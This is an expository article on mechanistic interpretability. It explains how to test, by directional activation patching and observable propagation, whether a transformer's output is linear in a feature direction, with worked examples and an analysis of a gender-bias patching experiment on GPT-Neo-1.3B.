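# Testing whether a transformer's output is linear in a feature direction by activation patching

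## What it means for a model's output to be linear in a feature

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Much of its work on language models assumes that one direction in the model's internal state represents a concept, such as whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, and that the output rises or falls in proportion to how far the state extends along that direction. If so, the output is *linear* in the feature. This assumption makes models much easier to analyse, but it can be wrong. One way to test it is to change the internal state only along that direction and compare the resulting output with the model's output on a different prompt. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) ran such a test on a gender direction, which they had derived from a model's weights by a method they call observable propagation.

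### Inside a transformer

A transformer language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the token is to come next. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a transformer's computation between input tokens and output logits as a stream. An embedding matrix converts each token into a vector of *d* numbers (512 in the original 2017 transformer, several thousand in many later models). The vector passes through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks, and each block computes new vectors from it and adds them to it. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. After the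 last block, an unembedding matrix converts this total into logits.

Each block contains attention heads and an MLP layer. An attention head moves information from one word to another. It compares the vector at the current position with those at earlier positions, weights each position by how well they match, and outputs a weighted sum of linearly transformed vectors. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by another matrix. A normalization layer comes before each of them. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both give the next layer a vector of roughly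 standard size, however large the residual stream has grown.

Activation patching tests which of a model's activations, the vectors inside it, matter for a given behaviour. It needs two prompts that differ in one controlled respect. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give a suitable pair: "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Here the "He" sentence is the base prompt and the "She" sentence is the counterfactual prompt. The researcher runs the model on both, then runs it on the base prompt again with one activation swapped in from the counterfactual run, and measures how the output changes. Most of what the model computes about English grammar or monarchs is the same in both runs, so it drops out of the comparison. The output is easier to handle as a single number than as a logit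 for every token in the vocabulary. Dunefsky and Cohan define an *observable* as a fixed weighted sum of the logits, for instance the logit of " she" minus the logit of " he".

### Readable, influential, straight-line

Swapping in a whole activation can show that the activation matters, but it leaves open whether anything about it is linear. The word "linear" is itself a problem here, because it runs several claims together. Write x for an activation and v for a *feature direction*, a fixed vector whose dot product with the activation, v·x, serves as the value of the feature. Someone who calls the feature linear may mean any of these:

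- The feature is *readable*: v·x gives its value.
- The feature is *influential*: moving x along v changes the output.
- The output is a *straight line* in the feature: for some constants a and b, the observable equals a + b(v·x), so equal steps in the dot product always produce equal steps in the output.

If a model is purely linear, its output is always linear in a feature direction. Suppose the model computes Wx for some matrix W and activation x, and n is the vector of weights that defines the observable. Then the observable is n·(Wx) = (Wᵀn)·x, so Wᵀn is a feature direction and the observable is its dot product with the activation. Dunefsky and Cohan point out that an attention head is also linear if its attention weights are held fixed. MLP and normalization layers are nonlinear.

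A two-dimensional example shows how normalization can make a model's output nonlinear in a feature. Let the activation be (x₁, x₂) and the feature direction be v = (1, 0), so that v·x = x₁. Suppose the rest of the model applies a simplified normalization, dividing the vector by its length, and then outputs the first entry. The output is then x₁/√(x₁² + x₂²).

| x₁ (the feature) | x₂ (everything else) | Output |
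|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 0.47 |

The feature is perfectly readable, since the dot product returns x₁ exactly. It also influences the output, because raising x₁ always raises the output for any nonzero x₂. But no choice of a and b fits the table. With x₂ at 3, raising x₁ from 0 to 4 adds 0.80 to the output, while raising it from 4 to 8 adds only 0.14. This is *curvature*, a departure from the straight line as the activation moves along the direction. The feature also has an *interaction* with the rest of the activation. When x₁ is 0, x₂ has no effect, but when x₁ is 4, the output is 0.80 or 0.47 depending on x₂.

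The outputs of real models level off in much the same way. Steering adds a multiple of a vector to an activation to push the model's behaviour in one direction. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) includes a proof that, as the multiple grows, the added vector becomes much larger than the prompt's contribution to the activation. After normalization, only the steering direction is left, and the logits settle at values that don't depend on the prompt. For small multiples, the logits may be roughly linear in the multiple. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) treats this linearity as a local approximation, based on the gradient of the logits at one activation, that isn't guaranteed to hold farther from that activation.

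A feature can also be readable from an activation without influencing the output. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the *formation* of a representation (can a linear function of the activation recover the feature?) from its *use* (does the later computation depend on it?). A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, tests only formation. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives some evidence that the difference matters in practice. Across 24 families of two-valued concepts, steering worked only in late layers, and it had no effect in layers where a concept was present but its direction did not line up with the output. Some of those concepts were present in a nonlinear form that a dot product would miss, so this is not a pure case of readable features without influence. Still, finding a concept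 in a layer was not enough to predict that steering there would have an effect.

There is also a mathematical reason to distinguish reading a feature from an activation and pushing the activation along a direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) observes that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, although both are stored as lists of *d* numbers. If we change the units of the activations so that every entry becomes ten times larger, a steering vector must also become ten times larger to have the same effect, while a probe's weights must become ten times smaller to give the same reading. Converting one into the other requires an extra assumption about how to measure angles and lengths. A test that measures a feature with v and then moves the activation along the same v makes that assumption, usually implicitly.

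### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. Park and colleagues trace it to the word vectors of the early 2010s, in which the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". They found researchers using the phrase in three senses: that such differences lie along a common line, that a linear probe can measure the concept, or that adding a vector can change the concept without changing others. They proved how these senses are connected, and the proof shows where linearity is nearly automatic.

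Suppose a model turns a text into a final vector λ, gives every word y an unembedding vector γ(y), and assigns y a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are then λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). If the difference between the female and male words' unembedding vectors points the same way for every such pair, the log-odds equal the dot product of λ with that shared direction, times a positive constant that depends on the pair. Adding c times a suitable vector to λ therefore raises the log-odds in proportion to c. The probability of the female word also increases with c, but not in proportion, because it cannot exceed 1. This is one reason to test linearity on logits rather than probabilities.

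However, λ is the last vector before the unembedding, after every MLP and normalization layer. Lee and colleagues point out that the guarantees of Park's theorem and others like it cover only the final layer. Experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, where no such theorem applies, and Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

The hypothesis has become more popular regardless. Lee and colleagues count 11 new papers that used the term in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025, and many of them assume the hypothesis to justify a linear method. Whether it is true depends on the version. The strong version says that models represent *all* features as directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a demanding form of it "almost certainly false" for transformers, but grants that for some features, adding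 more of the direction produces more of the behaviour over a useful range. The weak version says only that models represent *some* features as directions, which no counterexample can disprove. Lee and colleagues would replace both with a claim about one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one set of inputs.

Whether a feature is linear can depend on how it is described. In work that the survey cites on a model trained to play the board game Othello, linear probes classified pieces as "mine" or "yours" with 99% accuracy, but reached only 62–75% when classifying the same pieces as "black" or "white".

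Some features need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that several models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, projecting them onto the line through the center and Monday puts Tuesday and Sunday at the same point. The circle also affects the models' answers. Engels and colleagues asked models 49 questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They then moved the activation's position on the circle to a different day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation.

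Chris Olah argued in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the usual definition of linear features combines two separate ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Mathematical linearity requires that features combine by addition and that a stronger feature is a scaled-up version of a weaker one. A circular feature can satisfy both conditions, and Engels and colleagues accept the distinction between dimension and linearity. But these conditions concern how the model stores a feature, and they don't determine how the output responds when the feature changes.

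The weekday circle is another example of this. Its geometry is tidy, readable and influential, but the model's response to movement along it is far from proportional. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved an activation around the circle in equal steps at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. The output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly between weekdays, so the response looked like a staircase. The same movement at layer 28, near the output, gave a smoother curve. Engels and colleagues had seen hints of a continuous scale, in that "very late on Monday" sat slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift for clock times, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. Moving along the circle also barely changed the hour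 that the model predicted.

### What the residual stream is linear in

In the note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt asks what the residual stream is supposed to be linear in. His question challenges an argument people sometimes make for treating the output as linear in a feature, which is that every layer adds its output to the stream and addition is linear, so a vector added at one layer should carry through to the end.

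The residual stream at layer 20 is linear in the layers' outputs, because it is the sum of the token's embedding and everything that the attention and MLP layers up to that point have added, each with a weight of exactly 1. This does not necessarily make it linear in a vector added at an earlier layer. If a vector v is added to the stream just after layer 5, the sum at layer 20 still contains v and the unchanged outputs of layers 1 to 5. But layers 6 to 20 now receive different inputs, and each responds through its own nonlinear function. The new stream at layer 20 is therefore the old one, plus v, plus the changes in those fifteen layers' outputs, which have no simple relation to v. Hewitt attributes most of this nonlinearity to the MLP and normalization layers, and some to attention, which also draws on other token positions.

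The stream is therefore not linear in the input or in an earlier activation. Hewitt adds that residual connections are irrelevant here, because in a network without them each activation is also trivially a weighted sum of earlier layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the latest and 0 on the others. The logits, however, are linear in the last layer's vector (in most models, after one final normalization), which is also where Park's theorem applies.

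Adding vectors to the residual stream often works to some extent, and Hewitt does not deny this. Training with residual connections may favour functions for which it works. But this is an empirical finding, and it could fail for any particular feature at any particular layer. To test a feature, we run the model on the base prompt, shift the activation along the feature direction until its projection matches the one on the counterfactual prompt, and let the rest of the model run. We then check whether changing only this projection produces the output the model would have given on the counterfactual prompt.

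## Deriving the direction and checking its predictions

Before patching, the tester must choose which number to read off the model's output and which direction to shift the activation along. It also helps to check that the direction predicts the output on ordinary prompts. Dunefsky and Cohan took these steps for gender in GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open language model with 24 layers, 16 attention heads per layer and 2,048-dimensional activations.

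### Choosing the output measure

In the pronoun observable, the weight vector n has 1 for " she", −1 for " he" and 0 for every other token. Dunefsky and Cohan's observable for occupational bias puts 1 on " nurse", " teacher" and " secretary" and −1 on " programmer", " engineer" and " doctor", so it is high when the stereotypically female occupations have higher logits than the others. It is the sum of three logit differences, so a change of 3 is an average of one logit per pair. Both sets of weights sum to zero, so adding the same number to every logit, which changes no probability, doesn't change the observables either.

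The difference between two logits is also a log-odds, because the sum in the softmax cancels when we divide one probability by another:

log [p(" she") / p(" he")] = logit(" she") − logit(" he")

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer the logit difference to any other common measure, partly for a reason that applies directly to a linearity test. Apart from the final normalization, each vector that a head or MLP adds to the residual stream raises or lowers the logit difference by a fixed amount, whereas its effect on a probability depends on everything else in the stream. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 50% to 88%, but from 99% only to 99.9%. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives a more extreme example, in which going from 99% to 99.9999% takes another 9.22 logits. Log-probabilities work better than probabilities for unlikely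 tokens, but they also barely change once a token is nearly certain.

So a tester who measured probabilities would find curvature even in a perfectly linear model. Log-odds change in proportion to the amount of steering in a simplified model in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* and a derivation in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), as they do in Park and colleagues' theorem. Both assume linear features, so they are not evidence that real models have them. If a feature is linear, log-odds plotted against the amount of steering should form a straight line, and probability should form an S-shaped curve.

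The choice of measure changes ordinary patching results too. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL to find where it recalls facts. The last token of the subject looked more important when they measured probability than when they measured logit difference. They also argue that probability can miss components that make the correct answer less likely.

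Logit difference can also be misleading because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, it rises whether the right answer's logit goes up or the wrong one's goes down. On a base prompt with a male name, the model strongly favours " he". A patch that simply damaged the model would flatten its predictions and lower the logit of " he" relative to " she", which would look like progress towards the counterfactual output. Looking at the individual logits as well avoids this mistake.

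### From the observable to a direction

The feature direction for a linear model Wx is Wᵀn, and the same derivation works for an attention head once its attention weights are fixed. The head's output at position j is

Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xᵢ

where xᵢ is the activation at position i, Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight that position j gives to it, and the matrix W_OV determines what the head reads from xᵢ and writes to the stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, separate the two jobs. The "QK circuit" (query and key) computes the attention weights, and the "OV circuit" (output and value) computes what moves. They suggest a thought experiment: run the model once and record all the attention weights, then run it again with those weights frozen. In a model with only attention layers, and ignoring normalization, the logits are then a linear function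 of the input tokens.

With A frozen, the head's direct contribution to the observable from position i is Aᵢⱼ times n·(W_U W_OV xᵢ), where W_U is the unembedding matrix. Moving the matrices to the other side of the dot product gives the feature direction

v = (W_U W_OV)ᵀn

Suppose activations have two entries and the vocabulary has three tokens. The rows of W_U are (2, 1) for " she", (−1, 1) for " he" and (0, 3) for " it", and the observable is n = (1, −1, 0). Then W_Uᵀn is the " she" row minus the " he" row, or (3, 0). This would be the direction if the activation went straight to the unembedding. If it instead passes through a head whose W_OV has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), the direction is v = W_OVᵀ(3, 0) = (3, 6).

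We can check this with x = (1, 1). The head turns it into (3, 1), and the unembedding turns that into logits of 7, −2 and 3. The observable is 7 − (−2) = 9, which matches v·x = 3 + 6 = 9. If the head gives this position an attention weight of 0.5, the contribution is 4.5.

Heads can also form a chain, with a later head reading what an earlier one wrote. The direction for the whole path is then (W_U W′_OV W_OV)ᵀn, where W′_OV belongs to the later head and W_OV to the earlier one. Suppose an earlier head with rows (2, 0) and (−1, 1) feeds the head in the example. Multiplying (3, 6) by the transpose of the earlier head's matrix gives the path's direction, (0, 6). On x = (1, 1), the earlier head writes (2, 0), the later head also writes (2, 0), and the logits of " she" and " he" are 4 and −2. Their difference of 6 again matches the dot product of the direction with x.

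The same activation therefore has a different direction for each path that starts from it. In the example, the first entry matters to the single head but not to the two-head path. Patching the activation can't isolate one path, because the shift reaches everything downstream. Dunefsky and Cohan also warn that the length of a direction derived along one path doesn't reflect an early head's total importance, because the head feeds many paths.

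Freezing the attention weights may also make a direction's length a misleading measure of a head's effect. Dunefsky and Cohan computed the pronoun direction for every head in GPT-Neo-1.3B and ranked the heads by its length, expecting longer directions to mean bigger effects. They compared this ranking with one from path patching, a version of activation patching that changes what one component passes along a chosen route and leaves the other routes unchanged. The two rankings shared three of their top four heads, but the head with the longest direction, in layer 18, was not in the top four for path patching. They suggest that the attention weights may be responsible. A head could have a large effect on any name it attended to, but still do little because it attends elsewhere.

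### The algorithm, and where to take the gradient

Observable propagation extends this calculation to paths that include MLPs and normalization layers. It starts at the output and works backwards:

1. Set y = W_Uᵀn. If the model normalizes the stream before unembedding it, let f be that normalization and set y to the gradient of n·(W_U f(x)) instead.
2. Go back along the path one component at a time. At an attention head, replace y with W_OVᵀy.
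3. At a nonlinear layer f, replace y with the gradient of y·f(x), taken at some chosen activation x₀.
4. At the start of the path, y is the feature direction.

The gradient generalizes the transpose to nonlinear functions. If f(x) = Wx, the gradient of y·f(x) with respect to x is Wᵀy at every point. If f is nonlinear, the gradient depends on the point x₀ where we take it, and it gives the best linear approximation only near x₀. The choice of x₀ matters little for normalization layers, since they hardly rotate the direction, so the difficulty is with MLPs.

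An MLP's contribution to an observable may level off, or *saturate*, at both ends. Suppose the contribution is g(x) = tanh(x₁) + 0.1x₂, where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. At x₁ = 0, the gradient is (1, 0.1), which points almost entirely along x₁. At x₁ = 3, tanh is nearly flat, so the gradient is about (0.01, 0.1) and points almost entirely along x₂. Using the gradient from this saturated region would give the wrong direction, because moving x₁ from −3 to 3 changes g by 1.99, while the same move in x₂ changes it by only 0.6.

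Dunefsky and Cohan avoid this by taking the gradient at a point where g is zero. They start with one activation where g is clearly negative, for instance from a prompt with a male name, and one where it is clearly positive. An MLP is continuous, so g must equal zero somewhere on the straight line between them, and they find such a point by constrained optimization. They reason that the MLP is less likely to be saturated there than at either extreme.

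This heuristic is sensible but not guaranteed to work. The crossing point is a blend of two activations, and perhaps no prompt would produce it. Even when the direction is right, its length can be very wrong. In the tanh example, a straight line with g's slope at x₁ = 0 predicts that g will rise by 6 as x₁ goes from −3 to 3, about three times the actual rise. The algorithm always returns a direction, even when the path is highly nonlinear.

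The method's main advantage is that it needs almost no data, because it computes the direction from the weights. Choosing the path still takes a few runs of the model. Dunefsky and Cohan used a greedy search that finds the connections with the largest path-patching effects, extends each backwards, keeps the best, and repeats. For pronouns, they used a path that starts at the name and runs through heads in layers 6, 9 and 13. For occupations, they used a single pair of prompts and found many paths that began with the same heads in layers 6 and 9. The occupation direction had a cosine similarity of 0.966 with the pronoun direction (1 would mean parallel). Dunefsky and Cohan conclude that the model uses the same gender feature for both tasks.

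### Comparing the dot product with the output

If the output is a + b(v·x), it should vary linearly with v·x on ordinary prompts, without any patching. Dunefsky and Cohan took the 100 most common male and 100 most common female names that GPT-Neo stores as single tokens, and put each into three templates for the occupation observable, such as "My friend [NAME] is an excellent", which made 600 prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the dot product of the occupation direction with the activation at the name, and the observable at the end of the prompt. The squared correlation, r², was 0.88, meaning that the best-fitting straight line accounted for 88% of the variance in the output.

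They also searched about a million tokens of ordinary text for those with the highest dot products with this direction. Most were female names, such as "Rita" and "Catherine", or endings of female names. The lowest included " husband", " brother" and " his". This is reassuring, because an error in the derivation would be unlikely to produce a direction that sorted words by gender.

If labelled data is available, there are simpler ways to get a direction. *Regression* finds the weights w for which w·x best predicts the output or the label. The *mean difference* is the average activation for one class, such as female names, minus the average for the other. Dunefsky and Cohan compared both methods with observable propagation on predicting pronouns, predicting the party of American politicians (" Democrat" against " Republican" after prompts of the form "[NAME] is a") and telling C code from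 Python. The code task has no single output to predict, so they evaluated it with the AUC, the chance that a random snippet in one language scores higher than a random snippet in the other.

| Task | Observable propagation | Regression | Mean difference | Training data for regression and mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns (r²) | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.899 | 60 prompts |
| Political party (r²) | 0.427 | 0.295 | 0.0605 | 60 prompts |
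| C or Python (AUC) | 0.9974 | 0.9971 | 0.9052 | 50 snippets |

For pronouns and code, the training size is the amount of data regression needed to match the direction derived from the weights, and 60 prompts were enough. This is an impressive result for observable propagation if labels are scarce, but it makes little difference otherwise.

I would not put much weight on the political result, where observable propagation had an r² of 0.427 and regression had 0.295. The dataset has only 80 politicians. Regression trained on 60 of them and was tested on the other 20, so its r² has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.63. Observable propagation needed no training data and was tested on all 80. Regression also had to choose 2,048 weights from 60 examples, so many different directions would have fitted its training data perfectly. An r² of 0.427 is not a good fit for a supposedly linear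 feature either, since a linear fit to the dot product leaves more than half of the variance in the output unexplained. This direction followed a single head in layer 15, and the model may well use others.

### What a high r² leaves open

These comparisons changed the names, and with them everything the model computes from a name, not just the feature. Suppose the output is 3a + 5b, where a is our feature's value and b is another feature's value, and both are −1 for every male name and 1 for every female name. Then a predicts the output perfectly, with an r² of 1. But changing only a from −1 to 1 moves the output from −8 to −2, while changing the name moves it from −8 to 8. GPT-Neo shows this kind of discrepancy. Despite the r² of 0.88, patching along the occupation direction moved the average output less than a third of the way to its counterfactual value.

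Nearby directions are also hard to tell apart by correlation. In one head in layer 17, the directions for " she" against " he" and for " her" against " him" had a cosine similarity of 0.988. Dunefsky and Cohan took the dot product of each direction with activations from a million tokens of text and found an r² of 0.957 between the two sets of values. If one direction predicts an output well, the other probably will too, whichever one the model uses.

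With two groups of names, r² can be high even if the direction captures only the group. For example, if the output averages −4 for male names and 4 for female names, with a standard deviation of 1.5 within each group, a variable that recorded only the gender of the name would have an r² of 16/(16 + 2.25), or 0.88. That variable would not explain why the model's output differs between "Mary" and "Rita". It would also not show the shape of the response between the groups, since a straight line can join any two points. Computing r² separately for male and female names would be a harder test and would take little extra computation.

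Even when values are spread evenly over the whole range, r² detects curvature poorly. If x runs evenly from 0 to 1 and the output is x², their r² is 0.94, although the slope rises from 0 to 2.

A low r² is more informative than a high one because it can rule a direction out. If the dot product doesn't predict the output on ordinary prompts, either the direction is wrong or other things affect the output more, and there is little point in using the direction for a linearity test.

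### Directions that read well and directions that move the output

Regression and the mean difference gave similar scores for pronouns, but which one we patch along can still matter. Suppose an activation has two entries, x₁ = c + noise and x₂ = noise, where c is the concept and the noise is the same in both. Computing x₁ − x₂ cancels the noise and leaves c, so regression finds the direction (1, −1). But when c changes, only x₁ changes, so the mean difference is (1, 0). Patching along (1, −1) would also change x₂, which does not depend on c.

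Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether this matters in three language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a family of directions that runs gradually from one kind to the other:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the mean difference, I is the identity matrix, and Σ describes how activations vary within each class. When λ is very large, Σ has little effect and w_λ points almost along the mean difference. When λ is small, the formula gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons, as a good probe should. They compared steering effects at a fixed side effect, measured as the change in the model's predictions on unrelated text, because otherwise a direction could appear to steer better only by disturbing the model more.

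The best probes had an AUC of 0.96–0.98, against 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. When used for steering on truthfulness, however, the best probe moved the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. On sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two did better, although this advantage largely shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering. Still, for these two concepts, steering worked better with directions closer to the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

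Other results suggest that reading a feature is a poor guide to changing it. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation, on a medical task, between a probe's confidence on an example and the effect of steering on that example (r = −0.002). *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction that would make answers more accurate, including a probe's weights, a mean difference and three trained adapters. All seven changed the output, but none changed it as intended. The evaluations in this second paper were small.

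Observable propagation also gives a reading direction, but derives it from the model's own weights. A probe's direction can reflect anything that correlates with the label, whereas v is the direction a particular path of heads reads, so v is more likely to influence the output. But real activations don't necessarily move along v when the name changes.

If the output depended only on v·x, any shift that brought v·x to its counterfactual value would produce the counterfactual output, whether we moved along v, the mean difference or another direction. If two such shifts give different outputs, the output also depends on something other than v·x.

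### Choosing the layer

The tester also has to pick the layer. Jayadev Billa's *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* has the most direct evidence on how much this choice matters. Billa applied the model's final normalization and unembedding directly to activations from earlier layers, skipping the layers in between, and measured how often the correct next token ranked first. This accuracy is the *linear accessibility* of a concept at that layer. Billa also trained a small MLP to correct each activation before unembedding it, as a nonlinear probe for information that was present but not linearly accessible.

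In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the two measures gave different results. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,", the nonlinear probe was 91% accurate at layer 5, but linear accessibility stayed at zero until layer 18. At the middle layer, linear accessibility was zero for all five kinds of task that Billa tried, and adding a mean-difference direction there had almost no effect. Billa writes that the nonlinear probe was more than 70% accurate at layer 15 for all five. That can't be right for word transformations (such as "The opposite of hot is") and analogies, since the tables give their best accuracy at any layer as 65% and 63%. The gap between the two measures is clearest for sequences, arithmetic and geography.

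The nonlinear form of the information is only part of the explanation. Billa also trained ordinary linear probes to separate prompts with one particular answer from the rest, and they were more than 93% accurate at every layer. For sequences, steering at the layer where this probe did best raised the probability of the target token by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. With 2,304 dimensions and a few hundred prompts, a linear probe can nearly always separate two groups.

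Linear accessibility predicted the steering effect better. Across 23 or 24 two-valued concepts in each of five models, peak accessibility had a rank correlation of 0.86–0.91 with the largest steering effect. Part of this correlation is trivial, because concepts with no accessibility also had no steering effect. Among concepts with an accessibility above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but stayed at 0.84 or higher in the other three.

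These steering effects are measured as changes in probability, so they have the problems described above. If a token starts at 0.01%, adding 2 to its logit raises it to only 0.07%, which would look like no effect. Some of the zeros at middle layers may therefore hide real changes in the logits, although in the examples where Billa generated text, steering at the middle layer left it unchanged. The text describes gender as an exception because it has high accessibility, but steering raises the probability of "she" by only 0.012. It explains that the probability was already about 0.4. That explanation is hard to accept, because a small change in logits moves a probability of 0.4 almost as much as one of 0.5, where the effect is largest. A table in the same paper gives the rise as 0.151, one of the largest of all the concepts, which would mean that gender is not an exception.

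Linear accessibility usually appears only in the last quarter of a model, but this needn't count against Dunefsky and Cohan's choice of layer 6 out of 24 in GPT-Neo. The measure skips the intervening layers and tests whether an activation already lines up with the unembedding. Their direction lines up with what a head in layer 6 reads, and heads in layers 9 and 13 carry the result forward. Low linear accessibility is a good reason to distrust a mean-difference direction at an early layer, but it doesn't rule out a direction derived from a path to the output. The natural place to patch such a direction is where the path begins, which here is the name token just before layer 6.

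## Running the feature patch and computing the gap

A feature patch needs a base prompt, a counterfactual prompt, a layer, a token position and a direction y of length 1. Let x_base and x_cf be the two prompts' activations at that layer and position. The test then has four steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record the two activations and the two values of the observable.
2. Compute how far apart the projections are: d = (x_cf − x_base)·y.
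3. Run the model on the base prompt again, but replace x_base with x_base + d y, and let the later layers run as usual.
4. Subtract the patched value of the observable from the counterfactual prompt's value. The result is the gap.

The patched activation is therefore

x_patched = x_base + ((x_cf − x_base)·y) y

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the same formula for patching along one direction. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, call this method directional activation patching.

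Suppose y = (0.6, 0.8), x_base = (1, 2) and x_cf = (4, 3). The projections onto y are 2.2 and 4.8, so d = 2.6 and the patched activation is (1, 2) + 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.56, 4.08). It has the same projection as x_cf, 4.8, but differs from x_cf because its component perpendicular to y still has its base value.

The formula works only if y has length 1, and directions from a model's weights usually don't. The direction (3, 6) in the earlier example has a squared length of 45, so using it without rescaling would move the projection 45 times too far.

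If the model is linear and depends only on y·x, the observable is a + b(y·x) for some constants a and b. The patched projection is y·x_base + d(y·y). Since y·y = 1, this equals y·x_base + (y·x_cf − y·x_base), which is y·x_cf. The patched output is then a + b(y·x_cf), which is the counterfactual output, so the gap is zero. Any other function of y·x alone, even a nonlinear one, would also give a gap of zero.

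Makelov and colleagues point out that such a patch can change the output only if the two prompts have different projections on y and moving the activation along y can affect what the model does later. If the projections are almost equal, the patch does almost nothing and the gap is the whole difference between the prompts, which is not evidence for or against linearity. For this reason, d is worth checking before the gap.

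### The experiment on GPT-Neo

In an appendix, Dunefsky and Cohan used this patch mainly to test whether their occupation direction could reduce gender bias in GPT-Neo-1.3B. They took the 600 occupation prompts from the correlation experiment and paired each of the 300 female-name prompts with one of the 300 male-name prompts, using the male-name prompt as the base. They shifted the base prompt's activation at the name token, just before layer 6's pre-attention LayerNorm. They then doubled the shift to get a stronger effect on the bias.

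The appendix doesn't say whether the two prompts in a pair share a template. Ideally they would, because the words before the name also affect the activation at the name, and the words after it affect the output.

| | Male prompts | Patched, dose 1 | Patched, dose 2 | Female prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean bias score | −2.947 | −0.549 | 4.879 | 5.011 |
| Mean gap | 7.958 | 5.560 | 0.132 | 0 |
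| Mean absolute gap | 7.990 | 5.625 | 1.318 | 0 |

The female prompts score 7.958 higher than the male prompts on average. The patch at dose 1 raises the male score by 2.398, so it recovers 2.398/7.958, or 30%, of the difference. Dose 2 raises it by 7.826 and recovers 98%. A linear response would have recovered only 60% at dose 2, so the response has some curvature.

Dunefsky and Cohan treat the remaining gap as an indicator of how much the model's nonlinearity affects the feature. By this standard, a gap of 5.56 out of 7.96 logits is large. Tigges and colleagues patched along sentiment directions in Pythia-1.4B, a model of similar size. On movie reviews they had generated from a template, directions from five methods recovered between 63% and 110% of the logit difference. On real review sentences, the same methods recovered only 18–47%. GPT-Neo's 30% falls within the range for real sentences,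 but the template results are the closer comparison because Dunefsky and Cohan also used templated prompts. That comparison favors the methods Tigges and colleagues tested, however, since they reported each method's result at its best layer.

The 30% is puzzling because the same direction's dot product predicts the bias score with an r² of 0.88. Either the output isn't linear in the dot product, or it also depends on other things that change with the name, or both. We can't tell from the averages in the table how much each contributes.

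### Signed, absolute and normalized gaps

In the table, the mean gap at the double dose is 0.13 logits, while the mean absolute gap is about ten times larger, at 1.32. The mean gap is smaller because positive and negative gaps cancel. If the patched output falls 1 logit short in one pair and overshoots by 1 logit in another, the mean gap is 0 and the mean absolute gap is 1.

Comparing the two averages shows how much the shortfalls and overshoots cancelled. Let S be the average shortfall, counting pairs that overshoot as 0, and let O be the average overshoot, counting pairs that fall short as 0. The mean signed gap is S − O and the mean absolute gap is S + O. At the double dose, S = 0.72 and O = 0.59. The 98% is therefore partly due to cancellation, because the patch was off by 1.3 logits on average, about equally in both directions. At dose 1, S = 5.59 and O = 0.03, so almost nothing cancelled.

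The absolute gap, though, doesn't show whether the patch did too little or too much. It also includes every difference between individual names that has nothing to do with gender. If "Rita" makes " nurse" a little more likely than "Mary" does for a reason unrelated to gender, the absolute gap goes up.

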